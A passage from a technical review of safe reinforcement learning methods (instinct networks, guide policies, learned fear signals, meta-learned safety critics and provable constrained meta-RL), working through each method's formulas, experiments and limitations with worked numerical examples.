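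The constant H sets how cautious the instinct becomes. If a forward step has probability q of ending in a hazard, the average of the first factor is 1 − qH. With H = 100, this is negative whenever q is above 1 per cent, so if only the next step is considered, the best policy is for the instinct to take over above that risk. With H = 1,000, the threshold would be 1 in 1,000, and the robot might hardly move in a crowded area. D multiplies the whole reward, so it changes the strength of the learning signal but not the balance between safety and progress.

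The formula has a flaw if the program applies it literally. Progress is negative when the robot moves away from the goal, and inside a hazard it is multiplied by another negative factor, so the reward becomes positive. An instinct that backed the robot 0.02 units away from the goal within a hazard zone, with m still at 0.9, would earn 26.7 points. When m = 0, the instinct has full control and the reward is zero everywhere, so the instinct is not penalized for driving into a hazard. The trained instinct did not visibly exploit this, since it kept the robot out of the zones. But the reward relies on the policy nearly always heading for the goal, and it could fail with a different policy.

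### Transfer to new tasks

The researchers tested the instinct on two tasks. In Buttons, the robot had to press the correct one of four buttons, with eight hazard zones in random positions. In Push, it had to cross a grid of 20 hazard zones and then push a box to a goal on the far side. The researchers kept the box and the goal clear of the hazards because steering a box around them would have been extremely difficult.

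This test is harder than the first study's because the hazards had moved since the instinct network was trained and the policy had to learn a different task. Memorising the hazards' locations would not have been enough. However, the robot had separate simulated distance sensors for hazards, and a hazard produced the same kind of reading in all three tasks. The researchers also shortened the range of these sensors so that a crowded map would not overwhelm them. The test therefore required the network to respond to a familiar signal in new places, but included no new kinds of hazard.

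Neither of the two baselines had an instinct. One was a policy with random weights, and the other had trained on the first task and then continued learning on the new one. The researchers tuned the penalties for entering hazards to suit the baselines, and applied the same penalties to all the agents.

In ten training runs on Buttons, the agents with an instinct had a median of 608 violations, substantially fewer than either baseline. If that total covers all 300 rounds of training, each with 215 episodes of 1,000 steps, the rate was about one violation per hundred episodes. The previously trained policy had fewer violations than the random one, so some caution carried over even without an instinct. In an evaluation that ignored the hazard penalties, the agents with an instinct earned slightly less reward because they moved more carefully. During training, they could also get stuck when hazards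 blocked the way to the correct button.

On Push, the agents with an instinct avoided the hazards almost completely throughout training, while both baselines had large bursts of violations at the start. The median reward was similar for all three, though the previously trained policy did better in some episodes, probably because moving to a goal and pushing a box to one require similar skills.

The difference at the start of training is the best evidence so far for a signal that acts before the agent does, because the frozen instinct protects a new policy before any penalty has changed that policy. The previously trained policy is an especially useful comparison because it also had earlier experience, but its protection was part of a policy that kept exploring and changing.

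The study lacks some comparisons that would make its result easier to interpret. It did not run the 2020 method on the same tasks, so it cannot show whether evolving an instinct over several tasks would have worked better or worse than training it on one. It also changed the instinct's input, the training procedure and the environment all at once, and any of these changes might explain why the instinct now worked with a random policy. The study did not repeat the test of removing the instinct, which would show whether the new policies had learned any safe behavior themselves.

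The researchers did not run a constrained algorithm either. They quote the original Safety Gym benchmarks for a Buttons task, where unconstrained algorithms had about 200 collisions per episode, and constrained ones had about 25 but lost most of the reward. The researchers had changed the sensors and used only one type of hazard, so their result of one violation per hundred episodes can't be compared directly with these figures, though it would be far better than either.

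Grbic and Risi say that the trade-off between safety and performance still needs to be more predictable, and that instincts need better guarantees of transfer. They planned to try the method on simulated cars next. The project page, IT University of Copenhagen's *Safety and Life-long Reinforcement Learning*, lists only the two papers. The code for both is on GitHub under the account djole, but no independent replication appears to have been published.

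### A guide that the learner can outgrow

An instinct network handles dangerous situations throughout the agent's life, even if the policy could eventually handle them itself. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) cites the evolved instinct among earlier methods for safe adaptation, but its own method gradually reduces the protection. The method first trains a policy called the guide in a simulator or laboratory where safety violations are acceptable. The guide receives a cost for unsafe behaviour but no task reward, because the eventual task is unknown. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task under the guide's protection.

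A guide with no task could satisfy its cost limit by standing still. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues reward it for the distance between each state and the next, so it keeps moving and covers more of the environment. The 2021 instinct network was similarly pushed to move by the goal-seeking policy it trained with, but this tied its training to one goal.

In the real task, the guide collects the first experience. The student learns from that experience and also learns to imitate the guide. As the student becomes safer, it relies less on imitation and chooses more of the actions itself. This addresses a weakness of the evolved pair, whose violations rose from 0.05 to 8.6 when the instinct was removed. Yang and colleagues report that their students solved the new tasks faster than agents that learned from scratch or adapted an earlier policy, and did so within the safety limit. That limit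 applies to the expected total cost of an episode, so it permits occasional violations.

They also prove when a guide's safety carries over. Let Ξ be a mapping that turns each state of the real task into a state of the training task. If the two tasks have the same actions, and if any real states that Ξ treats as the same also have the same expected future cost for every action and policy, then

$$Q^c_{real}(s,a)=Q^c_{train}(\Xi(s),a)\le d_{train}\le d_{real}$$

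The cost value Q^c is the expected total cost after taking action a in state s, and d is each task's cost limit. The equality holds because the mapping preserves costs. The first inequality holds because the guide was safe in training, and the second because the designer chose a training limit no higher than the real one.

The theorem holds only if the mapping never groups together states with different risks. Suppose a guide learns to stop a robot 20 centimetres from a simulated stairwell, and the simulator does not distinguish carpet from polished wood. If the real robot skids on wood, two states that the guide treats as identical have different risks, and the theorem no longer applies. Grbic and Risi make a similar assumption when they require hazards to look the same in every task, though they offer no proof. The theorem also covers only policies that act on the simplified states, as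 the guide does. A student that has to find a goal needs information the guide was not trained on, so its safety depends on how well it imitates the guide and on when the method lets it take over.

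## Can a learned fear of past danger prevent the next mistake?

Instinct networks and guide policies learn about danger before the real task begins. An approach that needs less computation drops the outer loop and has each agent learn fear from its own accidents. This can work well for preventing repeated accidents. If a house has three stairwells that look alike, and one fall teaches the robot to fear them all, it may fall once instead of dozens of times. But the learned fear doesn't make the first fall any less likely. To prevent that fall, the fear has to come from something besides the robot's own accidents, such as another agent's experience or a model that treats unfamiliar places as risky.

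### Intrinsic fear

An agent that has already learned to avoid a danger may still need a separate fear of it, because neural networks forget. Suppose a robot has learned to stay away from the edge of a staircase. It now falls less often, so its recent experience contains fewer falls. As the network keeps training on that experience, its estimate of the edge's value can rise again. The robot then returns to the edge, falls, and has to relearn to avoid it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) addressed this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) summarise the problem in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* as agents periodically revisiting states that they have forgotten.

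The remedy is a second network, a classifier that estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe is only a few steps away. It learns from states that came shortly before earlier catastrophes and from states that did not. The Q-learning target is then reduced in proportion to the fear:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

Here λ sets the strength of the fear. The robot's short route along the stairwell is worth 8.1 without any fear. If the classifier gives the next tile a fear of 0.8 and λ is 10, the target drops to 0.1, and the robot will prefer the long route, worth about 6.6. If the short route were the only one, λ = 20 would make standing still look better than going to the dock.

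Intrinsic fear was designed to prevent an agent from repeating catastrophes. Its classifier has nothing to learn from until the first catastrophe, and may need several more before it recognises a neighbouring tile as dangerous. The classifier carries nothing over from earlier lifetimes. The penalty is applied after the agent moves, when it updates its values.

### Costs from remembered unsafe states

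An agent may return to a dangerous place because it underestimates the danger, even if it hasn't forgotten it. Gao and colleagues point to a systematic error in how constrained algorithms estimate cost. When the policy exceeds its cost limit, the update favors actions with a low estimated cost, and some estimates are low only because of noise. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is off by 2, up or down with equal probability. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. With four such actions, the lowest estimate averages 8.25. They compared the estimates of two standard algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 episodes and found that both consistently underestimated it.

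Their method, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states and adds an intrinsic cost for coming close to them. It compresses each state to a short list of numbers and measures the distance l from the current state to each of its ten nearest neighbours in the memory:

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{0.001}{l_i^2+0.001}}$$

Before MICE normalises the values, the cost is about 3.2 if all ten neighbours match the current state exactly, 0.95 if they are at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if they are at a distance of 1. The agent therefore starts to incur this cost before it re-enters an unsafe state. The weight on the cost rises when the agent has been underestimating danger and falls when it has been overestimating it. It also shrinks over time, which lets the cost estimate converge to the true value.

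Gao and colleagues ran MICE for 10 million steps on each of eight simulated tasks, six times per task. It exceeded the cost limit less than the baselines did and earned similar or better reward. On four running tasks with a speed limit, they report zero constraint violations throughout training. However, they count a violation only when the average episode cost exceeds 25, so a single entry into an unsafe state is not necessarily a violation. Over the 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps in each run, an agent could stay within this limit and still accumulate a total cost of 250,000.

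The most informative test replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and agents with a constant of 5 violated the constraint more often than agents with a constant of 3. Adding the same cost everywhere was evidently not enough, and the extra cost had to be in the right places.

Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on the cost after each policy update:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d-I+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

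Here d is the cost limit, I is the new policy's expected intrinsic cost, φ is the largest policy change allowed in one update, and ε measures how much the new policy could raise the cost in the worst state. The intrinsic cost tightens the bound, but the last term can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and φ = 0.01, that term is about 1,400 times ε, so an ε of 0.1 would allow the cost to exceed a limit of 25 by about 140.

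MICE has no outer loop, and its memory is empty until the agent reaches its first unsafe state. To keep the memory relevant to the current policy, it holds only states that the previous policy visited. An agent that had become safe would therefore add few new entries, which could bring back the forgetting that intrinsic fear was meant to prevent. For tasks such as driving, where unsafe experience is too expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data, so it could start with accidents that other drivers have had.

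### Fear learned from demonstrations

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. Their agent's fear comes from 38 scripted approaches to danger, which they liken to a parent warning a child about a hot stove. Each is a sequence of three images recorded as the script moves an agent towards the danger. Another 38 sequences lead elsewhere.

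A memory-augmented neural network, which can write to and read from an external store, learns to tell the two sets apart. During the task, it compares the agent's last three images with its memory and outputs the probability that the agent is repeating a dangerous approach. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward proportional to the probability. Because the network processes a sequence of images, it can in principle distinguish walking towards a road from standing near one.

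The test task was Sidewalk, from the 3D simulator Miniworld. The agent sees through a camera and has 150 steps to reach a goal along a sidewalk. Stepping into the street ends the episode without a penalty, so the agent gets the same zero reward as if it had run out of time. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 1,000 episodes, with five runs per setting.

| Agent | Average episode length | Fear reward per episode |
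|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115.1 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | −29.6 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 |

Fear kept the agents alive longer at the two lower thresholds. At 0.95, where only a near-perfect match triggered the penalty, agents with fear did slightly worse than agents without it.

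Hardly any agent reached the goal. The average extrinsic reward was at most 0.001 in every row, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that starts from a known optimal policy. The abstract's claim that the agent can solve this kind of environment is therefore too strong. The low reward also means that nearly all the episodes that ended early ended in the street. Even at the best average length, 135.4 steps, at least 97 of the 1,000 episodes must have ended in death, since one death can't shorten an episode by more than 150 steps. In one run with the threshold at 0.25, the agent moved to a spot where nothing resembled danger, which Sanchez and colleagues compare to generalised anxiety disorder.

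The single-image version failed because its fear reward never quite reached zero, averaging about −0.5 per step. At that rate, an agent that survives all 150 steps accumulates a penalty of about 73, while one that walks into the street after 20 steps accumulates about 10. This favored early death, and the agents did die sooner. An action bias would not have this problem, because adding the same penalty to every action's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

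The demonstrations also had no effect on the agent's behaviour in the first few episodes, which used an untrained policy. The network could recognise a dangerous approach before the agent's first move, but its output reached the agent only as a reward, and PPO updated the policy every 450 steps, the length of three full episodes. Although the agent needed no accident of its own to acquire the fear, it could still die before the fear had any effect. No outer loop shaped the fear, since the researchers wrote the script themselves.

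### Fear of a predicted accident

A car with a model of the road can apply its fear to a movement before carrying it out. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, built such a system, called SAGE, to help an already competent driving policy adapt to new conditions. The policy proposes an action, and an ensemble of learned models predicts what would happen over the next few steps. Fear combines the predicted probability of a safety violation, ĉ, with the models' uncertainty, σ̂:

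$$F=\beta\hat c+(1-\beta)\hat\sigma$$

If fear exceeds a threshold τ, an expert controller takes over before the car carries out the proposal. The expert may be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. The threshold depends on how badly the models have predicted recent events:

$$\tau=\tau_{max}-\rho\,(\tau_{max}-\tau_{min})$$

Hu and colleagues call this prediction error "curiosity", and ρ is its recent level on a scale from 0 to 1. Prediction error usually earns an agent a bonus for exploring, but here it makes the agent more cautious by lowering the fear threshold at which the expert takes over. Suppose fear is 0.4 and the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.6. On a familiar road with ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.56, so the policy keeps control. On an unfamiliar road with ρ = 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.28 and the expert takes over.

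The predicted-violation term has to learn from recorded accidents or near-accidents, but the uncertainty term does not, so in principle SAGE can prevent a mistake in a place where nothing has gone wrong yet. However, SAGE measures uncertainty by averaging the margin of error each model predicts for itself, which can miss disagreement between models. If one model predicts a cost of 0 and another a cost of 1, each with a margin of 0.05, the average is still 0.05, although the two disagree completely. If the models were wrong about an unfamiliar street but predicted small margins, the uncertainty term would stay low. Curiosity might detect the error, but only after the car has observed what happened next.

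Hu and colleagues tested trained policies on 100 unseen traffic scenes from Waymo data, both as recorded and with other vehicles altered to drive more dangerously. SAC and TD3 are standard algorithms without a safety component, and FNI-RL is an earlier method based on predicted fear.

| Method | Collisions, recorded traffic | Collisions, altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| TD3 | 20.6% | 46.6% |
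| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

These large improvements were measured after training. A separate experiment tracked performance during learning. After 1,000 episodes on one route, the researchers moved the car to a second route with new vehicles such as fire engines and ambulances. Fear and expert takeovers rose immediately, and SAGE's performance dropped much less than that of SAC and FNI-RL. This is good evidence that the fear signal responds to unfamiliar conditions. However, the expert on the second route was a policy already trained there with ordinary reinforcement learning, and SAGE's figures exclude any collisions during that training.

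Hu and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot in four indoor scenarios, with 20 trials in each. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials, compared with 70 for HG-DAgger, which learns from human corrections, and 58 for a conventional planner. Eighty successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4 per cent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that degraded sensors could distort the fear signal, and they do not claim to guarantee safety. SAGE has no outer loop, and much of its protection against a first mistake comes from an expert that can already avoid it.

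### A fear that biases choice directly

Psychologists distinguish two ways of learning about pain. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns what to expect in a situation regardless of what it does, and the expectation triggers a reflex such as pulling back. In instrumental learning, it learns the value of each action. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan et al., 2024) combines both in one agent, so that fear influences which action the agent chooses, without requiring an expert or a model of the environment.

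The instrumental part is a Q-learner, trained on reward and pain together. The Pavlovian part learns only the pain P(s) to expect in each state, as a positive number. The agent scores each action with a weighted sum of the two and chooses with a softmax:

$$\text{score}(a)=(1-\omega)\,[Q(s,a)-V(s)]+\omega\,P(s)\,w(a)$$

V(s) is the instrumental value of the state, w(a) is 1 for withdrawal actions and 0 for all others, and ω sets the influence of fear. Suppose the agent can approach or withdraw, the Q-value of approaching is 2 points higher than that of withdrawing, and the expected pain is 4. At a softmax temperature of 1, an agent without fear approaches 88 per cent of the time, while an agent with ω = 0.5 approaches 27 per cent of the time.

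Mahajan and colleagues compared fixed values of ω with one that changes with uncertainty. For each state, the agent keeps a running average Ω of the size of its prediction errors and sets ω to κΩ, up to a maximum of 1. Fear therefore has more influence where outcomes have been surprising.

In the main simulation, the agent crossed a grid with painful squares between the start and the goal. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, each painful square subtracted 0.1, and one move in ten slipped sideways. Over 1,000 episodes, agents with ω fixed at 0.5 incurred less pain than agents with ω fixed at 0.1 but took more steps. Agents with ω fixed at 0.9 pursued the goal poorly and did badly on both measures. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 and considerably faster. Its ω settled at 0.42 because the slips never became predictable. It also adapted better when the researchers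 moved the goal halfway through training, while the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 kept its old behavior.

Fear had a drawback in a T-shaped maze, where the larger of two rewards lay behind a painful patch. An agent without fear went to each reward about equally often. The stronger the fixed fear, the less the agent learned about the larger reward, because it rarely went there.

The researchers tuned κ separately for each grid by trying many values, which an agent with one life could not do. They therefore claim only that some value of κ resolves the trade-off.

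The flexible agent also has no fear on its first move. Ω and the table of expected pain both start at zero, so the agent has to be surprised and hurt before the bias has any effect. Fear loses influence when dangers are rare. If Ω moves a tenth of the way toward each new error, 20 uneventful visits to a state reduce it to 12 per cent of its earlier level. A stairwell where the robot slips once in a thousand trips would look predictable, and fear would have little influence when the robot slipped.

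### Jellyfish and electric shocks

Mahajan and colleagues looked for the same flexible fear in people by testing 28 volunteers in virtual reality. In each of 240 trials, a coloured jellyfish appeared, and the volunteer either touched it or pulled back. The right response avoided a painful shock 80 per cent of the time, and the wrong one 20 per cent. For two of the four colours, shocks were random during the first half of the experiment. Volunteers received 89 shocks on average, compared with about 66 for someone who always responded correctly and about 120 for someone who guessed.

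Direct measures of behaviour showed no significant effect. The researchers expected the bias towards pulling back to weaken as shocks became more predictable, but that test gave p = 0.76. The support comes from fitting models to the choices and comparing scores that estimate how well each model would predict new data, with lower scores being better. A plain learning model scored 8,202, and adding a constant preference for touching or pulling back lowered this to 7,960. A fixed fear lowered it only to 7,948, while a flexible fear lowered it to 7,864. The flexible model also did best when the researchers included reaction times.

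This is moderate evidence for a fear that changes over time. It is weaker evidence that uncertainty drives the change, because uncertainty only decreased during the experiment. Volunteers who got used to the shocks might show the same pattern. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would also make some colours less predictable in the second half.

### Would the agent accept a lethal act for a large reward?

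eLife published its peer reviews alongside an earlier version, the preprint *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making*. The first reviewer objected that a fixed linear weighting isn't safe in any strict sense, because the agent will choose death if the promised reward is large enough. The reviewer called the model "useful for avoiding cumulatively excessive pain but not instantaneous destruction" and suggested ruling out options beyond a fixed threshold of harm.

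The arithmetic supports the objection. Let D be the Q-learner's preference for the dangerous action over withdrawal. The agent favours the dangerous action whenever

$$D>\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}\,P(s)$$

With an expected pain of 10 and ω = 0.5, any preference for the dangerous action above 10 outweighs the fear, and at a preference of 15 the agent takes that action 92 per cent of the time. With ω = 0.9, the preference must exceed 90. Only at ω = 1 is no preference strong enough, and the agent then ignores reward altogether. The flexible rule can set ω to 1, but only where prediction errors are large.

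The authors replied that a separate fear memory protects against large rewards "up to a point", because successful avoidance does not overwrite it. That is a real advantage over a single value that mixes reward and pain, but with this reply the authors concede the reviewer's main point. They also argued that animals' reward utility curves are typically convex, but their argument works only if the curves are concave, so that each further unit of reward adds less. They agreed that ruling out options could work better in some cases, especially for an agent that plans, and said they had chosen a model-free learner for simplicity.

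The same reviewer suspected that an ordinary Q-learner with a larger penalty for pain would do just as well, a comparison the authors had not run. In the published article, they accept that an instrumental system alone might produce similar behaviour and no longer argue that a separate fear system is necessary.

### Where the first warning comes from

Before the main simulation, the researchers trained the Pavlovian agent in the same grid, with only punishments and random starting points, to learn which action counts as withdrawal in each square. Another reviewer called this unrealistic because the agent would have to encounter a lot of danger to learn to avoid it. The researchers replied that the pre-training stands in for evolution. They had also tried having the agent learn the withdrawal actions during the task itself, and the totals for pain and steps were similar.

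This pre-training is the closest any of these methods comes to an outer loop. But it uses the same map on which the agent is later tested, and it selects actions that reduce pain without measuring how well a new learner does with them. It also teaches the agent only which way to escape. The agent still has to discover which squares hurt, so the pre-training does not help it avoid the first injury.

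A learned fear could apply in new places if it were tied to a cue that the agent can detect from a distance. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, use features of radio signals as such cues. Their simulated agents search for a hidden target, learn which signals go with good or bad outcomes, and use those associations to bias each choice towards approach or avoidance. Shan and colleagues report that these agents learn faster and spend less time in regions of high uncertainty than agents using standard methods. If a familiar warning signal appears at a new site, such an agent could turn away before anything has gone wrong there. It would still have to learn what each signal means, and without earlier lifetimes to draw on, it might first learn this from an accident.

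## How do meta-learned risk estimates and constraints compare?

A robot that has fallen down simulated stairs in many houses could use that experience to estimate, in a new house, how likely each move is to end in a fall. A designer can check this estimate against how often the robot actually falls, which isn't possible with a learned reward or an instinct network. If the robot falls on half of the moves it rated at 10 per cent, the estimate is wrong. The designer can also set a limit on acceptable risk and enforce it directly.

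### Adapting a risk estimate to a new environment

In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan and colleagues introduced the safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a violation after an action:

$$Q_{risk}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_{risk}^{\,t}\,C(s_t)\Big]$$

C is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and a violation ends the episode. The critic learns before the real task begins, in an environment that behaves like the one where the agent will work and from data that must include unsafe actions.

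Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, dropped that last requirement. They reasoned that when a robot's motors or joints change, the unsafe states stay the same but different actions lead to them. Their method has three phases:

1. The outer loop takes recorded moves from several environments, each labelled safe or unsafe. It uses MAML to find starting weights for the critic from which one gradient step on an environment's data gives accurate risk estimates there.
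2. A much smaller dataset from the new environment adapts the critic. The same data train a recovery policy, which picks the actions that the critic rates as least risky.
3. The agent learns its task in the new environment. If the risk of a proposed action is above a threshold, the recovery policy's action replaces it before the agent acts.

The default discount was 0.8 and the default threshold was 0.1. A violation that is certain to happen in ten steps therefore has a risk of 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, enough to trigger the recovery policy, but a violation eleven steps away has a risk of 0.09, which is below the threshold. The recovery policy would start too late for a robot that needed more than ten steps to brake.

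MESA was tested in five simulated domains. The changes between environments were hidden from the agent, so it could detect them only by their effects.

| Domain | What changed | Moves per training environment (violations) | Moves in the new environment (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Response to movement | 10,000 (680) | 100 (15) |
| Navigation 2 | Response to movement | 10,000 (1,200) | 200 (36) |
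| Cartpole | Pole length | 20,000 (4,500) | 1,000 (200) |
| HalfCheetah | Which joint had no power | 400,000 (14,000) | 40,000 (2,400) |
| Ant | Which joint had no power | 400,000 (113,000) | 40,000 (11,200) |

The most informative baselines were a critic trained only on the new environment's data and a "multi-task" critic trained on all the data without MAML. MESA had up to half as many violations as the comparison methods, with similar task performance. The gains were largest on the two walking robots. In navigation, the multi-task critic did almost as well, probably because the safe routes hardly changed. CARL, an earlier method based on a learned model, had few violations on the walking robots, mainly because it made little progress.

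These are violations from the third phase only. By then, a random policy had produced the new environment's dataset, and in HalfCheetah the robot's head was touching the floor in 2,400 of the recorded steps. Luo and colleagues found that MESA worked nearly as well with a quarter of this data, which would still include about 600 such steps. It performed worse with an eighth or less. MESA therefore makes it safer to learn a task in an environment where accidents have already happened. Luo and colleagues suggest that the data could come from accident logs, but these would only help a robot entering a building where other robots had already had accidents.

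They also say the critic is pessimistic at first because its data consist largely of violations. The counts in the table don't support this, because violations made up only 3.5 to 28 per cent of the training moves. The critic is more likely pessimistic because it first estimates risk for the careless policies that collected the data.

The published pseudo-code may contain an error, possibly just a misprint. It stores the task policy's proposed action in the critic's data even when the recovery policy acted instead. If implemented as written, this would teach the critic that a dangerous proposal led to a safe outcome, so the critic would come to underestimate the risk.

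### Switching to a separate safety policy

A safe starting policy may not stay safe once it begins learning a new task. Yang and colleagues found that starting two constrained algorithms from a safe policy did not make their learning safer and sometimes seemed to hurt. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) avoids this problem by freezing the safety policy and training a second policy to explore.

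The safety policy learns in a simulator that can start it in any state. It learns to return to a safe set of states, such as those where a drone hovers steadily, and its critics estimate how many steps that will take. But the number of steps jumps from finite to infinite at the point of no return, and a neural network tends to smooth out such jumps, which makes some doomed states look recoverable. The researchers therefore added a function h(s) that rises gradually towards failure and is positive only in failed states. A second set of critics learns from the target

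$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s')+\gamma\max\big(h(s'),R(s',a')\big)$$

where R is the critic's own estimate for the next state and action. The maximum stops safe steps from cancelling out a failure. If a path has h values of −3, −3 and 1, their sum is −5, which looks safe, but their maximum is 1, which reveals the failure.

The critics predict a range of outcomes, and the switching rule uses the average of the worst 10 per cent. While the agent is exploring, the rule estimates the risk if the safety policy took over now. When that risk passes a threshold, the safety policy takes control and keeps it until the exploring policy's next action looks safe enough. The rule does not check each exploratory action before it happens, so this threshold must be low enough to allow for one bad action.

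The tests used a cart balancing a pole and a simulated drone, both of which fail if the agent does nothing, so they are harder than settings with an emergency stop. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues report at most 27 mistakes per run with the cart and 7 with the drone, and some runs had none. Ordinary goal-directed learning made far more mistakes, but it reached about 98 per cent of the cart's goals, compared with 70 per cent for the safe method. With the drone, success rates were similar.

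The number of mistakes depended heavily on which pre-trained safety policy the agent used. In a failed episode, the critics disagreed strongly before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had too little training in those states. This disagreement could serve as a warning, but the current switching rule does not use it. The method has no outer loop over tasks. It carries over to new goals because the physics stays the same, so a drone that can recover in one part of a room can usually recover in another.

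### Provable safety at test time

Neither MESA nor the switching method guarantees safety. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a safety guarantee for agents that train on many constrained Markov decision processes and then face a new one. Its main assumptions are that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, that training takes place in a simulator where violations are acceptable, and that at least one policy satisfies the constraint on every task by a margin ξ.

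During training, the algorithm collects a set of tasks so that nearly every task in the distribution is within a small distance ε of one in the set. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference in their rewards, constraints, starting states or transition probabilities. The algorithm stores a near-optimal policy for each task in the set, plus one cautious policy π_s that is safe on every task in the set.

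In the new task, the agent starts with π_s. It then selects the stored policy π_l with the highest predicted reward and gradually mixes it in:

$$\pi=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_s+\alpha\,\pi_l$$

At the start of each episode, the agent picks one of the two policies at random and follows it to the end. If the average rewards and constraint values differ too much from the predictions, the algorithm discards π_l and tries another. If they match for long enough, α rises towards 1.

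By their definition, exploration is safe if every policy the agent runs satisfies the constraint in expectation. The theorem states that this holds for all of them with probability at least

$$1-26\delta-9\delta\ln\mathcal{C}$$

where δ is a chosen error rate and 𝒞 is the number of tasks needed to cover the distribution. The learning time also grows in proportion to 𝒞. The best earlier model-based method without meta-training has a term |S|²|A| in its place, which is 9,604 for a grid with 49 squares and four moves. Meta-training therefore saves time if the tasks are similar enough for a few to represent them all. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better on the hardest distributions.

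A policy that is safe in expectation can still cause accidents. Suppose the discount is 0.9, so that constraint values run from −10 to 10, and anything from 0 up counts as safe. The cautious policy scores 1, and the candidate scores −10, the worst possible. The first mixture gives the candidate a weight of at most 1/21, so the mixture's score is at least (20 × 1 − 10)/21 ≈ 0.48, which satisfies the constraint. At a weight of 1/21, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of following the candidate at least once in 100 trips.

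The formal conditions are also hard to meet. With the same discount, ε must be less than about 1/1,500 of the safety margin. If ten tasks are enough to cover the distribution, 99 per cent confidence requires δ ≈ 0.0002, and the training algorithm starts by sampling about 1.8 billion tasks. For a margin of 1 and 100,000 planned trips, the agent must make about 69,000 trips with the cautious policy before it first mixes in another policy. Constants this large are common in worst-case proofs. An algorithm may work well with far less data, but the theorem would not apply to it.

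Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a 7-by-7 grid. The tasks differed only in how often a random move replaced the agent's choice. The best route was a shortcut between unsafe squares when random moves were rare, and it followed the edge of the grid when they were more frequent. Over ten test tasks, the algorithm lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of three baselines. Because all four methods began with the same cautious policy and satisfied the constraint, the experiment is evidence for faster learning rather than greater safety.

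The constraint in this test was also loose. Each step in an unsafe square cost 10, and the limit on expected discounted cost was 1.5. A visit after five moves has a discounted cost of about 5.9, so an agent could make one such visit on a quarter of its trips and stay within the limit.

### A cost limit for every episode

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that adapts without changing its weights. As in RL², the network's input includes the history of earlier episodes, but here that history contains costs as well as rewards. The training objective requires the expected cost of every test episode, including the first, to stay within a limit the user chooses.

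The method penalises only the cost above the limit in each episode, so a low-cost episode can't offset a high-cost one. Suppose the limit is 3 and two episodes cost 6 and 0. A penalty on the total would be zero because the second episode makes up for the first, but this method still counts the first episode's excess of 3.

Moeini and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the update rule converges only to optimal policies that satisfy the limits. The proof supports the training objective but does not guarantee that a trained network will stay within the limits on a new task. They report better results than earlier safe meta-learning methods, including in tests that placed goals and obstacles outside the training range.

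### Safety that depends on what the agent believes

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, object that constraints on average cost allow violations in individual states. They instead estimate the probability that the agent will never enter an unsafe state. This probability depends on the agent's information state s = (x, b), where x is its physical state and b is its belief, the probabilities it assigns to the tasks it might be facing.

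For example, a robot might not know whether a landing is carpet or polished wood. Near the stairs, it can always stop in time on carpet but only 60 per cent of the time on wood. If both floors are equally likely, approaching the stairs has a safety value of 0.8. The robot could first test its brakes well away from the edge, where it would skid 80 per cent of the time on wood and 10 per cent on carpet. If it doesn't skid, the probability of wood drops to 18 per cent and the safety value rises to 0.93. If it skids, the safety value falls to 0.64. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot may approach the stairs only if it has braked without skidding, even though the stairs and the robot's position are the same in each case.

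The best achievable safety value satisfies a recursive equation:

$$Q_h^*(s,u)=g(s)\sum_{o}O(o\mid s,u)\,\max_{u'}Q_h^*(s',u')$$

Here u is an action, g(s) is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if not, O is the probability of observation o, and s′ includes the belief after that observation. To make learning stable, Li and colleagues add a discount γ_h. The discounted value is the probability of staying safe if the episode has a 1 − γ_h chance of ending after each step, so it can underrate distant dangers. With γ_h = 0.99, an action that is certain to cause a violation 300 steps later still gets a safety value of 0.95. Li and colleagues prove that the discounted value approaches the undiscounted one as γ_h approaches 1.

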